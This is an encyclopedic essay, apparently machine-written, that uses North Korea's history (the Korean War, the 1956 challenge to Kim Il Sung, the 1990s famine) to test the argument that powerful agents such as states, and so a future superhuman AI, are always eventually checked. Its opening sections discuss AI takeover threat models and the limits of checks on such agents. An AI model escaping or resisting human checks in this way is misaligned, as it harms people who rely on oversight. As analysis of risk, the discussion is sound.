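# North Korea as a totalitarian state that neither its citizens nor outsiders have brought under control

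## The claim that powerful agents are eventually checked, and the state that tests it

North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, is a one-party state of roughly 26 million people on the northern half of the Korean peninsula. Its founder, Kim Il Sung, took power in 1948 with Soviet backing and ruled until he died in 1994. His son Kim Jong Il followed him, and his grandson Kim Jong Un has ruled since December 2011. Through the Workers' Party of Korea, the family controls the army, the police, the press and nearly every association a citizen can join. The country fought South Korea and the United States from 1950 to 1953, went through a famine in the 1990s and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Kim Jong Un arrived in Beijing on December 1, 2026. *North Korean leader Kim makes first state visit to China* (Lee and Feng, 2026) described the trip as the first state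 visit there by a North Korean leader since his grandfather's in 1982.

The country also matters to an argument about artificial intelligence. Some people who doubt that AI will end in catastrophe point out that humanity already lives alongside superhuman agents, namely states, and has survived them. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. States combine the minds and labor of many people, and so can do things far beyond any individual.
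2. Some states have pursued goals that were terrible for the people inside and around them.
3. In the end, something stopped every one of those states.
4. A superhuman AI would be another agent of this sort, powerful and possibly badly motivated.
5. So something will probably stop a dangerous AI too.

The claim that something has always stopped powerful agents is about history, so one country can count against it. North Korea is the obvious candidate, since it has lasted 78 years and nobody has stopped it yet.

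### From corporations to states

A version of the argument about companies came first. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) summarizes the case for catastrophe in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning they push toward particular outcomes. Second, their goals will probably be very bad for people, because nobody knows how to specify a good goal or reliably give one to a machine. Third, a set of such systems could take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by slowly gathering money and influence.

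Grace then replaced "AI" with "corporation" and went through the steps again. Companies are goal-directed, because that is profitable. A company that cared only about revenue might do well for a while and then use its influence in ways that blatantly harm society. Companies can also draw on far more intelligence than any one person has. A few parts of the argument do not carry over, such as the premise about what machine-learning training tends to produce, but Grace did not think they were essential. If the reasoning were sound, corporations should be on course to take control of the future. They cause real problems, but hardly anyone thinks those problems will destroy humanity. The argument therefore proves too much, because the same steps lead to a conclusion that we have good reason to reject.

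Corporations may be a special case. Grace suggested that the humans in them can rein them in somewhat, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough. But then the case for AI catastrophe has to include that factor and show why it would not protect us from AI as well. Grace still thought existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but objected to treating it as overwhelmingly likely. If the objection is right, the world should look much as it does now, with large organizations seeking power and causing trouble that people can keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". The definition matters because it could cover a dictator contained behind a minefield as well as a factory owner who pays a fine for polluting a river.

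If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful agents, the governments of the United States and China may be a better comparison than corporations, because they are much larger and stronger than any company. Governments carried out the great political massacres, built the nuclear stockpiles, and have apparently come close to using them several times. They may even be the reason corporations look so tame, since no government would let a company keep its own nuclear arsenal. But no government has ever ruled everybody, and none seems to last forever. It is unclear whether this record as a whole supports or undermines the case for AI risk.

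States are also a better test than companies, which answer to courts, regulators and police. A state has no such authority above it, so only its own people or other states can stop it. That seems closer to the situation people would face with an AI more capable than the institutions meant to supervise it, although states and AI systems differ in ways that weaken the comparison.

Elsner (2025), in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, took the comparison furthest. In Elsner's view, the best candidates for practical superintelligence are systems of many cooperating agents, and such systems may not be new, because states already unite different intelligences to reach superhuman goals. States also have problems that worry AI researchers, including principal-agent problems, in which someone who acts on another's behalf follows interests of their own. Another is instrumental convergence,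 the tendency of very different goals to give an agent the same reasons to gather power and resources. Elsner found two restraints in political philosophy that might also work on artificial systems, the liberal idea of checks and balances and the political theorist Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy. Elsner used legitimacy to describe how the preferences of a state's constituents limit what it does.

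Some states have far fewer of those restraints than others. In 2014, a United Nations commission on North Korea recommended that the country introduce "genuine checks and balances" on its leader and ruling party, which implies that it lacked them. Elsner also saw that the restraints can weaken, and warned that computing could reduce the number of people who take part in a state's decisions.

### The historical premise

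*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024), published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is the strongest published statement of the claim that something always stops totalitarian states. The rulers of such states claim control over all organized life through a single party, a single ideology, terror and a monopoly on information. Clare wrote that some of these regimes have lasted for decades, but that they "have all inevitably succumbed" to outside pressure, resistance at home or a gradual change in their values.

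Clare gave examples of how powerful regimes are checked. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. Rival groups or popular movements can undermine a regime from within. A regime may also soften or fall apart when an oppressive leader dies or steps down, which Clare called the succession problem. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

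But in the same profile, Clare noted that the Kim dynasty had "survived 76 years and counting", then contradicted this by saying that such regimes "have inevitably fallen". Clare's other wordings are easier to defend. The shorter 80,000 Hours essay *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) says that even the most successful totalitarian regimes "rarely survive more than a few decades", which allows for exceptions. Elsewhere, the profile makes a weaker claim, that no oppressive regime has yet kept itself unchanged for much longer than a hundred years. North Korea is too young to test that claim. It is already old for a totalitarian regime, however, having outlasted Soviet rule in Russia, which lasted 74 years (1917 to 1991), not the 79 given in the profile.

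Clare worried that AI could remove the forces that brought earlier regimes down, by giving one state a decisive military lead, making resistance impossible to organize, and pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. Still, the historical pattern influenced Clare's forecast. In the EA Forum version of the profile, 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, Clare gave a would-be eternal dictator a 5% chance of success, assuming that this is possible and somebody tries it. The number is low partly because Clare expected the rest of the world to resist. David Althaus, a researcher with a long-standing interest in the subject, thought the overall risk was considerably higher, and suggested that the expectation of resistance might be one source of the disagreement.

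### Three things "checked" can mean

Much of the disagreement about North Korea comes from loose use of the word "checked". A *check*, as the word is used here, is any force, inside or outside a state, that can stop or reverse what its rulers do. A check amounts to *correction* if it changes the rulers, their goals or how they treat their people. It amounts to *containment* if it limits the harm that the state does beyond its borders while leaving the rulers in place. So somebody who says that dangerous states are "eventually checked" might mean any of these:

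- The regime ends. Conquest, revolt or collapse removes the rulers and their system.
- The regime mends its conduct. The same party or family may stay on, but it stops doing the worst things.
- Others bound its harm. The rulers carry on at home as before, and their neighbors are tolerably safe.

A regime can be corrected by being reformed or by being ended, and Clare's premise is about ending. As a prediction about North Korea, it is weak because "eventually" sets no date. The regime has lasted 78 years, and the premise would still not be refuted if it lasted 200. A regime can also do immense harm before it ends. The Khmer Rouge ruled for only four years and killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in that time. The argument about AI requires that something stop the dangerous agent before it does irreparable damage, and this does not follow from the fact that no regime lasts forever.

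Mending and bounding are easier to look up because they concern what a state does now. The most thorough outside investigation of the country is the place to start on mending.

### What the United Nations found

In March 2013 the UN Human Rights Council set up a commission of inquiry, chaired by Michael Kirby of Australia, with Sonja Biserko of Serbia and Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia as its other members. North Korea rejected the inquiry and never let the commissioners in, and China turned down their request to visit its side of the border. The commissioners relied on more than 80 witnesses and experts, who testified in public in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and on more than 240 confidential interviews. Their standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which is enough to justify a criminal investigation but not a conviction.

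The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) describes a state that claims total control of organized social life. The Workers' Party runs associations that citizens have to join, and uses them to watch and direct what people do each day. Children learn obedience to the leader from an early age, the state media are the only legal source of information, and nobody may leave their province without a permit. The commissioners observed that North Korea has many attributes of what twentieth-century political scientists called a totalitarian state.

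North Korea's most distinctive institution is *songbun*, a hereditary classification of families by political loyalty. Officials sorted the population into loyal, wavering and hostile classes, based largely on what people's ancestors had done under Japanese rule and during the Korean War. For decades songbun was the most important influence on where people could live, what jobs and schooling they got, how much food they received and even whom they might marry. The capital, Pyongyang, is reserved for the most loyal, while families under suspicion live in remote, poor districts. By 2014 money from the markets had begun to weaken these distinctions. This discrimination also protects the rulers, because it keeps the people with the most reason to rebel far from the centre of power. The commission concluded that the rigid social order makes challenges to the political system less likely.

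The state backs up songbun with political prison camps. The commission estimated that four large camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people, and that hundreds of thousands had died in such camps over five decades from starvation, forced labor, torture and execution. People enter without trial, and their families do not learn what became of them. In the past the police often took relatives as well, to the third generation, though the commission found this less common by 2014. Punishing relatives deters resistance, because a person willing to risk their own life might not be willing to risk a grandchild's.

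The commission found crimes against humanity that included extermination, enslavement, torture, rape and knowingly causing prolonged starvation. It called them "essential components" of the political system rather than excesses, and found that the policy behind them came from the highest level of the state. Kirby compared the crimes to those of the Nazis, apartheid South Africa and the Khmer Rouge (AFP, *UN says rights deteriorated in N.Korea in last decade*, 2025), three regimes that no longer exist.

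Investigators could not enter North Korea, and their witnesses were mostly people who had escaped, who are not a random sample of the population. Satellite images show that the camps exist and operate, but nobody can count prisoners from them, so the range of 80,000 to 120,000 is an informed estimate. The existence of the system is much better established, since former guards, former inmates and people who lived nearby described it independently. The government denies that there are any such camps.

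### Whether the state has mended its conduct

Eleven years later, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) revisited the commission's list in *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), which covers January 2014 to May 2025 and draws on 314 interviews with victims and witnesses who had left the country. The office found that human rights had not improved overall and had worsened in many respects. North Korea had not carried out most of the 19 recommendations the commission had made to it. At least four political prison camps were still running. Songbun remained pervasive, although the government denies that it exists. At least six new laws since 2015 had extended the death penalty, and the authorities had executed people for distributing foreign media.

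Some conditions did improve. Former detainees described slightly less violence from guards, cameras in detention facilities and a complaints procedure, though complaining was still dangerous. People with disabilities, whom the state used to expel from the cities, can now live in Pyongyang. Outside pressure also seemed to work briefly. Just after the commission published its findings in 2014, North Korea held family reunions, invited the UN High Commissioner to visit and opened talks on technical assistance. It reversed several of these steps after the Security Council put its human rights record on the agenda that December. These changes suggest that others can have some effect on how the state behaves, but they are small, and the main parts of the system remain in place. North Korea is therefore a fairly clear counterexample to the mending reading of the claim.

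The evidence on the bounding reading is more mixed. North Korea has not invaded the South since 1950 and rules nobody outside its own borders, but it has done harm abroad. The 2014 commission judged that well over 200,000 people from other countries may have become victims of enforced disappearance, most of them through the Korean War and the organized migration of ethnic Koreans from Japan that began in 1959. In 2025 the government confirmed that it had sent soldiers to Russia's war against Ukraine. Its capacity for harm is also growing. Six days before the Beijing visit, Kim inspected nuclear facilities and called for a wider role for tactical nuclear weapons. O'Carroll (2026), in *In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties*, took the trip as evidence that Kim can greatly speed up the weapons program and still stay on good terms with China and Russia, the country's two patrons,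 the stronger states that keep it supplied and protected.

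## Removal by foreign armies and foreign patrons, 1950 to 1956

Foreign conquest removed Hitler, Mussolini and the Khmer Rouge from power, and in October 1950 it nearly removed Kim Il Sung. In September 1956 the Soviet Union, which had put Kim in power, and China, which had rescued him, sent senior envoys to Pyongyang to overrule him in front of his own party. Kim backed down, waited for them to leave and then carried out his original plan.

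### The war that Kim started

Kim owed his position to foreigners. Shen (2008) used declassified Chinese and Soviet files to describe Kim's rise in *Alliance of "Tooth and Lips" or Marriage of Convenience?* Kim had led anti-Japanese guerrillas in Manchuria, escaped to the Soviet Far East and commanded a battalion there. The Soviets sent him home in September 1945, pushed the local nationalists aside and put him in charge of the northern half of the country.

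By April 1949 Kim was planning to take the South by force. Mao Zedong told Kim's envoy that China would help if the South attacked with Japanese support, but warned against striking first because the American general Douglas MacArthur could bring troops over from Japan faster than China could respond. Stalin also opposed the plan until early 1950. According to Shen, he then forced the war on Mao, who had wanted to finish reunifying China first. Mao appears more responsible in Soviet records that South Korea released in the 1990s. The Los Angeles Times' *Mao, Stalin Gave Kim OK to Wage War, Documents Say* reported, based on those records, that both men had approved the attack.

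Kim's army invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, took Seoul within days and drove the defenders into the southeastern corner of the peninsula. On September 15, MacArthur landed roughly 70,000 troops at Inchon, near Seoul and far behind the front, and the invasion collapsed. Kim reported to Moscow that his army had ceased to exist and that only foreign troops could save his state, according to NK Econ Watch's *Stalin and Korean War*. He asked Stalin for those troops and was told to ask China.

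By the end of September, the United Nations had achieved its original aim of pushing back the invasion. The war then became an attempt to end the regime. South Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel, the prewar border, on October 1. On October 7, the UN General Assembly voted 47 to 5 to take all appropriate steps to ensure stability throughout Korea and to hold elections for a single government, which gave American troops political justification to follow. They and the South Koreans captured Pyongyang on October 19.

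### Two weeks in October

Mao at first refused to send troops, telling Kim's envoy, Pak Il-u, on October 3 that China would help in any other way it could. The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War* quotes a message in which Mao explained to Stalin that Chinese intervention might lead to open conflict with the United States and drag in the Soviet Union. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, also wanted to refuse, but Stalin kept pressing Mao.

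On October 12, 1950, with no Chinese army on the way, Stalin advised Kim to evacuate North Korea and withdraw his remaining troops to the north. In a telegram the next day, he asked Kim to postpone the evacuation because the Chinese had made a new decision, and in another on October 14 he annulled the earlier advice altogether. China would send soldiers, and the Soviet Union would supply their weapons.

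One reason Mao changed his mind was that a hostile army in North Korea would threaten China itself. The Chinese slogan was that the two countries were as close as lips and teeth, and that when the lips perish the teeth grow cold. The Chinese communists were also indebted to North Korea for its help during their civil war. Shen records that North Korea took in 15,000 of their sick and wounded soldiers, with their families, and that more than 520,000 tons of their goods went through its territory. TIME's *New Light on A Dark War* reported official evidence that Mao acted on his own, whereas historians had long assumed that he was obeying Stalin.

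The first Chinese troops, about 260,000 in all, began crossing the Yalu River on the day Pyongyang fell. By early December they had retaken the city, and in January 1951 they captured Seoul. UN forces recovered Seoul that spring but did not try again to conquer the North. MacArthur wanted to carry the war into China, and President Truman dismissed him in April. The front settled near the old border, and after two years of negotiations the commanders signed an armistice on July 27, 1953.

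ChinaFile's *Why Won't China Help With North Korea?* gives an estimate of 2.5 million civilian deaths in the war. About 36,500 Americans died, and China's official count of its own dead is close to 200,000. Kim, who had started the war, governed roughly the same territory after it as before.

The regime could not resist conquest by itself and survived because China, a much stronger state, intervened. Less than four months after invading the South, it had lost its army and its capital, and its main backer had told it to leave. Chen (1994), in *China's Road to the Korean War*, judged that Chinese intervention saved it from "imminent collapse". Nazi Germany had no such rescuer in 1945. China intervened because the advance that was destroying Kim's state was also taking an American-led army to the Chinese border. Anyone planning to remove Kim by force after 1950 had to reckon with the possibility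 of fighting China as well.

### The critics of 1956

The rescue gave China and the Soviet Union a good deal of power over Kim. ChinaFile puts the number of Chinese troops still in North Korea in 1956 at 440,000, and the economy depended heavily on Soviet aid. The two countries were better placed than anyone else to remove Kim without another war.

In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, denounced Stalin's crimes and the cult of personality around him. This was awkward for Kim, who had modeled his own rule on Stalin's. At its congress that April, Kim's party admitted to a personality cult in Korea, but only around Pak Hon-yong, the leader of the southern communists, whom Kim had purged in 1953. Kim had Pak executed in 1956, although Mao had advised against it years earlier and the Soviet ambassador had tried to talk him out of it.

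*We Need Help from Outside* (Person, 2006) uses the Soviet embassy's records of its conversations with North Korean officials to reconstruct what happened next. The critics were senior communists, most of whom had made their careers abroad. Choe Chang-ik, trade minister Yun Kong-hum and trade union head So Hwi had come back from China, where many returnees had served with Mao's forces at Yan'an. Pak Chang-ok and Pak Ui-wan, both deputy premiers, were ethnic Koreans from the Soviet Union. Yi Pil-gyu, who ran the department of construction materials, had lived in China and studied in Moscow.

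They complained about both politics and food. They said Kim tolerated no criticism and had filled the leadership with flatterers. Yi Pil-gyu told a Soviet diplomat that nine of the 18 ministers had a "shadowy past". Officials had rewritten the history of the independence struggle to make Kim its hero, although the Soviet army had freed the country's political prisoners. About three-quarters of the state's capital investment had gone to heavy industry while the countryside went hungry. Yi Sang-jo, the ambassador in Moscow, told Soviet officials that the country was short of food and housing. He asked that Khrushchev or Mao speak to Kim, explaining that "we need help from outside".

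Kim spent June and half of July touring friendly communist countries. Soviet leaders criticized him in Moscow, and he promised to change. After he came home, several critics visited the Soviet embassy to say they would confront him at the next plenum, a full meeting of the party's Central Committee. One of them tried to recruit the foreign minister, Nam Il, but he was loyal to Kim and went to the embassy for advice. The Soviet chargé d'affaires suggested that Nam Il talk the Soviet Koreans out of criticizing Kim, since this might look like a Soviet plot. Person thinks Nam Il probably then told Kim what he knew.

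### How the August plenum went

Kim used the warning well. He postponed the plenum from August 2 to August 30 and announced the new date only the day before. He sent one critic, the construction minister, to study in Moscow. Yi Sang-jo reported that Kim had also threatened to expose Pak Ui-wan for squandering state money if Pak spoke up. *Telegram from the USSR Ambassador to the DPRK Ivanov* (1956) records the official agenda as a report on Kim's trip and a discussion of public health.

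Yun Kong-hum spoke anyway. He accused the party of rejecting the Soviet reforms and keeping the personality cult, and objected that Choe Yong-gon, one of Kim's old guerrilla comrades, had become a deputy chairman straight from the leadership of a different party. Choe Yong-gon stood up and called him a dog, and the audience shouted him down. Choe Chang-ik saw that the plan had failed. He said the party's policies were correct and it only needed to talk about the personality cult. When Pak Chang-ok tried to defend himself, the audience cut him off.

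That evening the critics found that somebody had cut their telephone lines. Yun, So Hwi, Yi Pil-gyu and an official from the culture ministry fled across the border into China. The plenum expelled Yun, So Hwi and Yi Pil-gyu from the party and removed Choe Chang-ik and Pak Chang-ok from their posts.

### Whether they meant to depose him

Early accounts, which relied on defectors and South Korean intelligence, described August 1956 as a coup that almost succeeded. Historians who have since worked in the communist archives disagree about it. Andrei Lankov, in *Crisis in North Korea* (2005), argues that the critics wanted from the start to have the Central Committee vote Kim out. Balázs Szalontai, who used Hungarian as well as Soviet documents, sees a desperate attempt to reverse the course of events that never seriously threatened Kim's rule. Person thinks the critics hoped to make Kim confess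 his mistakes and drop his worst appointees, and would have tried to remove him only as a last resort.

There is good evidence for Person's view. Pak Ui-wan and Yi Sang-jo both told the Soviets that Kim was a leader worth keeping who had bad advisers or too little training. But Yi Pil-gyu told the chargé d'affaires that a group was preparing to act against "Kim Il Sung and his closest associates" and aimed to replace the leadership either through criticism inside the party or by "forcible upheaval". Person suggests that Yi may have meant only the people around Kim, but that seems unlikely because Yi named Kim first. My best guess is that Person is right about most of the group and Lankov is right about Yi, since critics who had been meeting in secret for a few weeks may not have agreed on the outcome they wanted.

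It probably made little difference to the result. After the April congress, Kim's old comrades and loyalists held nine of the 11 full seats on the Standing Committee, which ran the party between plenums. Kim could match anything the critics offered waverers, and nobody has shown that the critics had any troops. But they had foreign sympathizers, who now took up their case.

### Mikoyan and Peng in Pyongyang

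On September 5, Yi Sang-jo gave the Soviet foreign ministry a letter describing the purge and asking for help. The Soviet leadership discussed it the next day. Anastas Mikoyan, one of Khrushchev's closest colleagues, was about to attend a Chinese party congress in Beijing, and on September 18 he met Mao to decide what to do.

Mao said that Kim was "still doing the Stalin thing" and killed whoever opposed him, and Mikoyan warned that the Korean party would collapse if this went on. Yet the Chinese minutes, *Conversation records between Chairman Mao Zedong and the Soviet Communist Party Delegation* (1956), show that before anyone left for Pyongyang, both men had ruled out removing him. Mao proposed telling Kim that they had not come to overthrow him but that he had to correct his style. Mikoyan agreed that nobody was preparing to overthrow him. They wanted a modest correction of his conduct,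 in which Kim would take the expelled members back and let the exiles come home without arrest.

Mikoyan flew to Pyongyang the next day with Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the Chinese troops in the Korean War. Both were alarming visitors, because Mikoyan had just helped push out Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Stalinist leader, and Peng had repeatedly humiliated Kim during the war.

The Soviet minutes of September 20, *Record of a Meeting between the Sino-Soviet Delegation* (1956), describe Kim accepting the delegation's advice "with great pleasure" and blaming the expulsions on the heated atmosphere in the hall. His colleagues insisted that the critics were guilty but agreed one after another that the party should show them magnanimity. Only Pak Ui-wan objected to the word "magnanimity", saying that the party ought to revoke the decision because it had been wrong.

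Mikoyan told Kim's colleagues that expelling Central Committee members three months after a congress had elected them was a sign of crisis. He also reminded them that they had to be careful because they could arrest or shoot people, which even President Eisenhower could not do. But in the same meeting, the envoys gave up their main threat, which was to replace Kim. Peng said that, in the Chinese party's opinion, nobody could replace him and nobody wanted to. Mikoyan added that replacing him would not solve the problem.

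Three days later, with both envoys present, the Central Committee voted unanimously to reverse the August decision. Choe Chang-ik and Pak Chang-ok regained their Central Committee seats, though not their government posts, and the men in China regained party membership. According to *Minutes of the KWP CC Plenum Held on 23 September 1956* (1956), speaker after speaker supported the reversal and then denounced the people it was meant to help. One accused them of rape and theft and said some workers wanted them shot. The exception was Pak Hun-il, the head of the party's agriculture department, who defended the critics' right to speak and called for the dismissal of three of Kim's allies. He withdrew the proposal after others demanded an inquiry into his own behavior.

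### How Kim undid the reversal

After the envoys left, two ambassadors remained to ask about the agreement. The September meetings had called for the press to publish the resolution. Kim printed only a short summary and told the Soviet ambassador that he had promised only to consider publishing the whole text. He later offered to circulate the decisions in a party brochure, without the passage that quoted Mikoyan and Peng. Foreign parties had forced the decision on the members, and Kim explained that the members might think so if they learned of the visit.

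Person reports that one of the critics, Pak Chang-ok, became director of construction at a cement factory. Kim's government offered another, Choe Chang-ik, a job looking after historical monuments, which he turned down. The four exiles stayed in China and asked for their families to join them. Yi Sang-jo refused an order to come home and remained in the Soviet Union, which later rejected a demand to extradite him.

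In 1958 Kim purged the critics again, and by then he was also able to remove the wider groups of Soviet Koreans and China returnees from the party leadership. Neither the Soviet Union nor China sent a delegation to intervene, as they had in 1956. Later rivals would have to come from the circle he had chosen himself.

### Why the patrons did not press on

In 2006, Person could not explain why Mikoyan and Peng had not replaced Kim, because the most important files were still closed. Documents released since then answer much of the question, and part of the answer is that Kim was harder to remove than Rákosi.

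Mikoyan told Mao how he had removed Rákosi in Budapest. Crowds were shouting against the Hungarian leadership, the party newspaper was attacking it, and the Central Committee had lost its authority. When Mikoyan suggested to the Hungarian Politburo that Rákosi resign, nobody objected, and Rákosi agreed. In Pyongyang there were no crowds, and Kim's men filled the room. Mao said in the same conversation that it had been possible to get rid of Rákosi, but that Kim was harder to handle.

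They could presumably have used the Chinese troops, but North Korea faced American forces across the armistice line. Mikoyan told Kim's colleagues that a failure there would be a failure of the whole socialist camp. An open fight over the leadership was the kind of failure he meant, so the country's exposed position, which made Kim vulnerable to his enemies, also protected him from his allies.

On October 23, one month after the September plenum, people in Budapest rose up against communist rule, and in November the Soviet army crushed the revolt. The revolt came too late to explain why the envoys spared Kim in September, but it helps explain why Moscow did so little afterwards, when he was going back on his promises. The Soviets had replaced Hungary's Stalinist leader in July and had to invade the country in November, which gave them reason not to try the same thing in North Korea, with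 an American army across the border.

Mao had his own reasons for holding back. In ChinaFile's reading, he suspected that Moscow was plotting to remove Kim and feared a precedent that someone might later use against him. He was also starting to compete with the Soviets for leadership of the communist world and did not want to act as their instrument. His suspicion may have been wrong. ChinaFile calls Soviet plans to remove Kim quite possible but the evidence inconclusive, and in the September 18 minutes Mikoyan readily agrees to leave Kim in place.

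### Room between two patrons

Joint pressure worked briefly because Moscow and Beijing were still on reasonably good terms in September 1956. Kim could not play one government against the other while Mikoyan and Peng were acting together. After the two governments fell out, each had to worry that punishing Kim would push him toward the other.

China withdrew its troops first. Mao had told Mikoyan that Kim might respond to Chinese and Soviet interference by asking the Chinese army to leave, and that he was willing to withdraw it. Shen dates the final withdrawal to October 1958. ChinaFile interprets the withdrawal as Mao's way of persuading Kim that he had nothing to fear from China. If so, Mao gave up his strongest means of controlling Kim to keep him friendly. In 1959 Mao purged Peng Dehuai and blamed him for the 1956 intervention.

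In July 1961 Kim signed defense treaties with the Soviet Union and China within a week of each other. That October he told a visitor from Albania, whose government was quarreling with Moscow, that the foreigners of 1956 had come "with the intention of cutting off my head" and had left empty-handed. They did leave empty-handed, but the minutes indicate that Kim was wrong about their intention.

Kim sided loudly with Mao when the Sino-Soviet split became public in the early 1960s, and China rewarded him with generous aid. But Mao refused to give him an atomic bomb in the middle of the decade, and Kim would not follow China into the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of radical upheaval that began in 1966. By 1969 the two countries were close to fighting over their border. Within about a year, Mao was seeking Kim's friendship again.

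## The famine of the 1990s and the revolt that did not come

For about thirty years Kim Il Sung relied on aid from the Soviet Union and China, which competed for his loyalty. The Soviet Union covered North Korea's trade deficits and sold it coal and oil below the world price. These subsidies ended under Mikhail Gorbachev. Within a few years several hundred thousand North Koreans had died of hunger and related diseases, and many foreign officials expected the regime to fall.

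### How the food ran out

People can farm only about a fifth of North Korea, and the growing season is short. The government still set out to grow all the country's food. Haggard and Noland (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, describe how it tried to do this with tractors, electrified irrigation and some of the heaviest use of chemical fertilizer in the world. Yields rose, but the fertilizer plants needed petroleum and the tractors needed fuel, so the country depended on foreign oil to feed itself even though it called itself self-reliant.

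In 1990 the Soviet government demanded world prices for its exports to North Korea, payable in foreign currency. In 1991 alone, imports from Russia fell by an amount equal to 40% of everything North Korea imported. China made up some of the loss, and by 1993 it was supplying 77% of the country's imported fuel and 68% of its imported food. Then China asked for cash too, and its grain deliveries fell from 740,000 tons in 1993 to 153,000 in 1995.

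With less oil, the country had less fertilizer. Farms needed about 700,000 tons of nutrients a year to keep up their yields, and even in 2000, after a partial recovery, they had only 210,000. The government responded by planting more of the same crops closer together, which exhausted the soil, and by clearing hillsides for new fields, which let soil wash into the rivers. Factories were also short of power and parts, so they could not make exports to pay for food. In the summer of 1995, floods covered much of the farmland. Official figures for the lost grain range from 1.2 million to nearly 2 million tons.

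The government blamed the floods for the famine. The floods did great damage, but the harvest had already shrunk by more than 15% between 1990 and 1994. Natsios (1999), in *The Politics of Famine in North Korea*, attributed only 15% to 20% of the food deficit to floods and droughts. Noland and Haggard, replying to a reviewer of their book, pointed out that the first foreign food aid was already on its way when the floods hit.

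The loss of Soviet trade did not have to end in famine. Vietnam suffered a similar shock, reformed quickly and nearly tripled its exports between 1990 and 1995, while North Korea's fell by at least half. In 1991 the North Korean government launched a campaign telling people to eat two meals a day, but it did not openly ask for foreign food until 1995.

One reason for the delay was that bad news traveled slowly. The Kims had identified themselves with particular farming methods, down to the spacing of the plants, so an official who reported a poor harvest was in effect criticizing the leader. According to one agricultural expert who defected, local officials borrowed grain from each other to show inspectors. Kim Jong Il gave another reason for secrecy in a December 1996 speech that was smuggled out of the country. He said the Americans would invade at once if they knew that the army had no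 rice. Haggard and Noland cannot prove that the text is genuine but think it sounds authentic.

### Who the state fed

Between 60% and 70% of the population depended on the public distribution system, through which the state sold grain at token prices. People in the cities had no other legal source of grain. The daily ration depended on work and age, and ranged from 900 grams for heavy laborers to 300 for children. *The DPRK Famine of 1994-2000* (Lee, 2005) traces the cuts for one standard grade of worker, from 700 grams in 1955 to 608 in 1973, 547 in 1987 and 492 in 1992. The government called the 1973 cut a wartime reserve and the 1987 cut "patriotic grain".

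The worst hunger was far from the capital, Pyongyang. In 1994 the government suspended rations in four northern and eastern provinces and banned food shipments to them from the rest of the country. Natsios, a former head of American disaster relief, called this triage. In his view, the government gave up on the provinces that mattered least to its survival. Noland and Haggard agree that it favored some places, Pyongyang above all, but add that local officials elsewhere were hoarding grain and that there was little fuel to move it. They also doubt that the government meant to punish the northeast, where many of its industrial workers lived.

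Farm families had their own ration, and in 1995 the government cut it from 167 kilograms of grain a year per person to 107, which was too little to live on. Farmers began harvesting early and hiding the crop. In 1996 UN assessors reported that half the corn harvest, nearly 1.3 million tons, was missing. Soldiers sent to guard the fields were hungry themselves and took bribes to look away.

People can starve even when a country has enough food for everyone, as the economist Amartya Sen showed for several earlier famines. Haggard and Noland added up North Korea's harvests, imports and aid and found that the total stayed above minimum human needs throughout the 1990s. If officials had shared the food equally, nobody would have had to starve. This conclusion is not certain, because harvest estimates differ widely and, from about 1993, supply did fall below what people normally ate. Haggard and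 Noland also found that as food aid arrived, the government cut its own grain purchases and spent part of the savings on military imports. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind 2010) reports that in 1995 Kim Jong Il spent $1 billion on enlarging the palace where his father's body lies.

### Counting the dead

Estimates of the death toll run from about 225,000, the government's own figure, to 3.5 million.

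The high estimates of the death toll come mainly from defectors and refugees. Natsios put the toll at 2 to 3 million between 1994 and 1998. He relied partly on Hwang Jang-yop, a senior party ideologue who defected in 1997. An official had told Hwang that 500,000 people starved in 1995 and about a million in 1996. Natsios also used interviews with refugees in China, including a Johns Hopkins University survey of 440 migrants. Members of the migrants' households died at a rate of 4.3% a year from 1995 to 1997, compared with a national rate of 0.55% in the 1993 census.

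The death rate among these migrants was probably higher than in the country as a whole, because they came largely from the hungriest part of it and people from the hungriest households had the most reason to leave. Robinson, Lee and colleagues, in *Famine, Mortality, and Migration*, give the census population as 21.2 million, so an extra 3.75% a year for three years would mean about 2.4 million deaths. Noland and Haggard compare this calculation to applying the death rate in Darfur to the whole of Sudan.

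Demographers used population models instead. Goodkind and West (2001), in *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, estimated between 600,000 and 1 million deaths. The lower figure came from a survey of child malnutrition and the upper one from the pattern of deaths in China's famine after the Great Leap Forward. Haggard and Noland adopted this range, which is 3% to 5% of the population. After North Korea held another census in 2008, Goodkind, West and Johnson used it to lower the estimate to between 500,000 and 600,000. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), in *Demographic Changes in North Korea*, used the same two censuses and estimated 240,000 to 420,000.

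Estimates of the death toll could differ because two censuses 15 years apart show roughly how many people died in between, but not when they died or how many would have died without the famine. Goodkind (2015), in *On the Study of Population Structure of Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, traces the gap to Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek's assumption that death rates had returned to their pre-famine level by 2000. Under that assumption, life expectancy would have had to fall by three years between 2000 and 2008 to match the 2008 census, which in effect moves deaths from the famine to the years after it. Such a fall seems unlikely, because surveys over the same period found fewer malnourished children.

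Goodkind was defending his own estimate, but a separate team, Jeon, Kim and Park, also estimated 500,000 to 600,000 deaths, which makes that range the best supported. Both teams had to rely on censuses taken by the North Korean government. That many deaths would be close to 3% of the population.

### The collapse that experts expected

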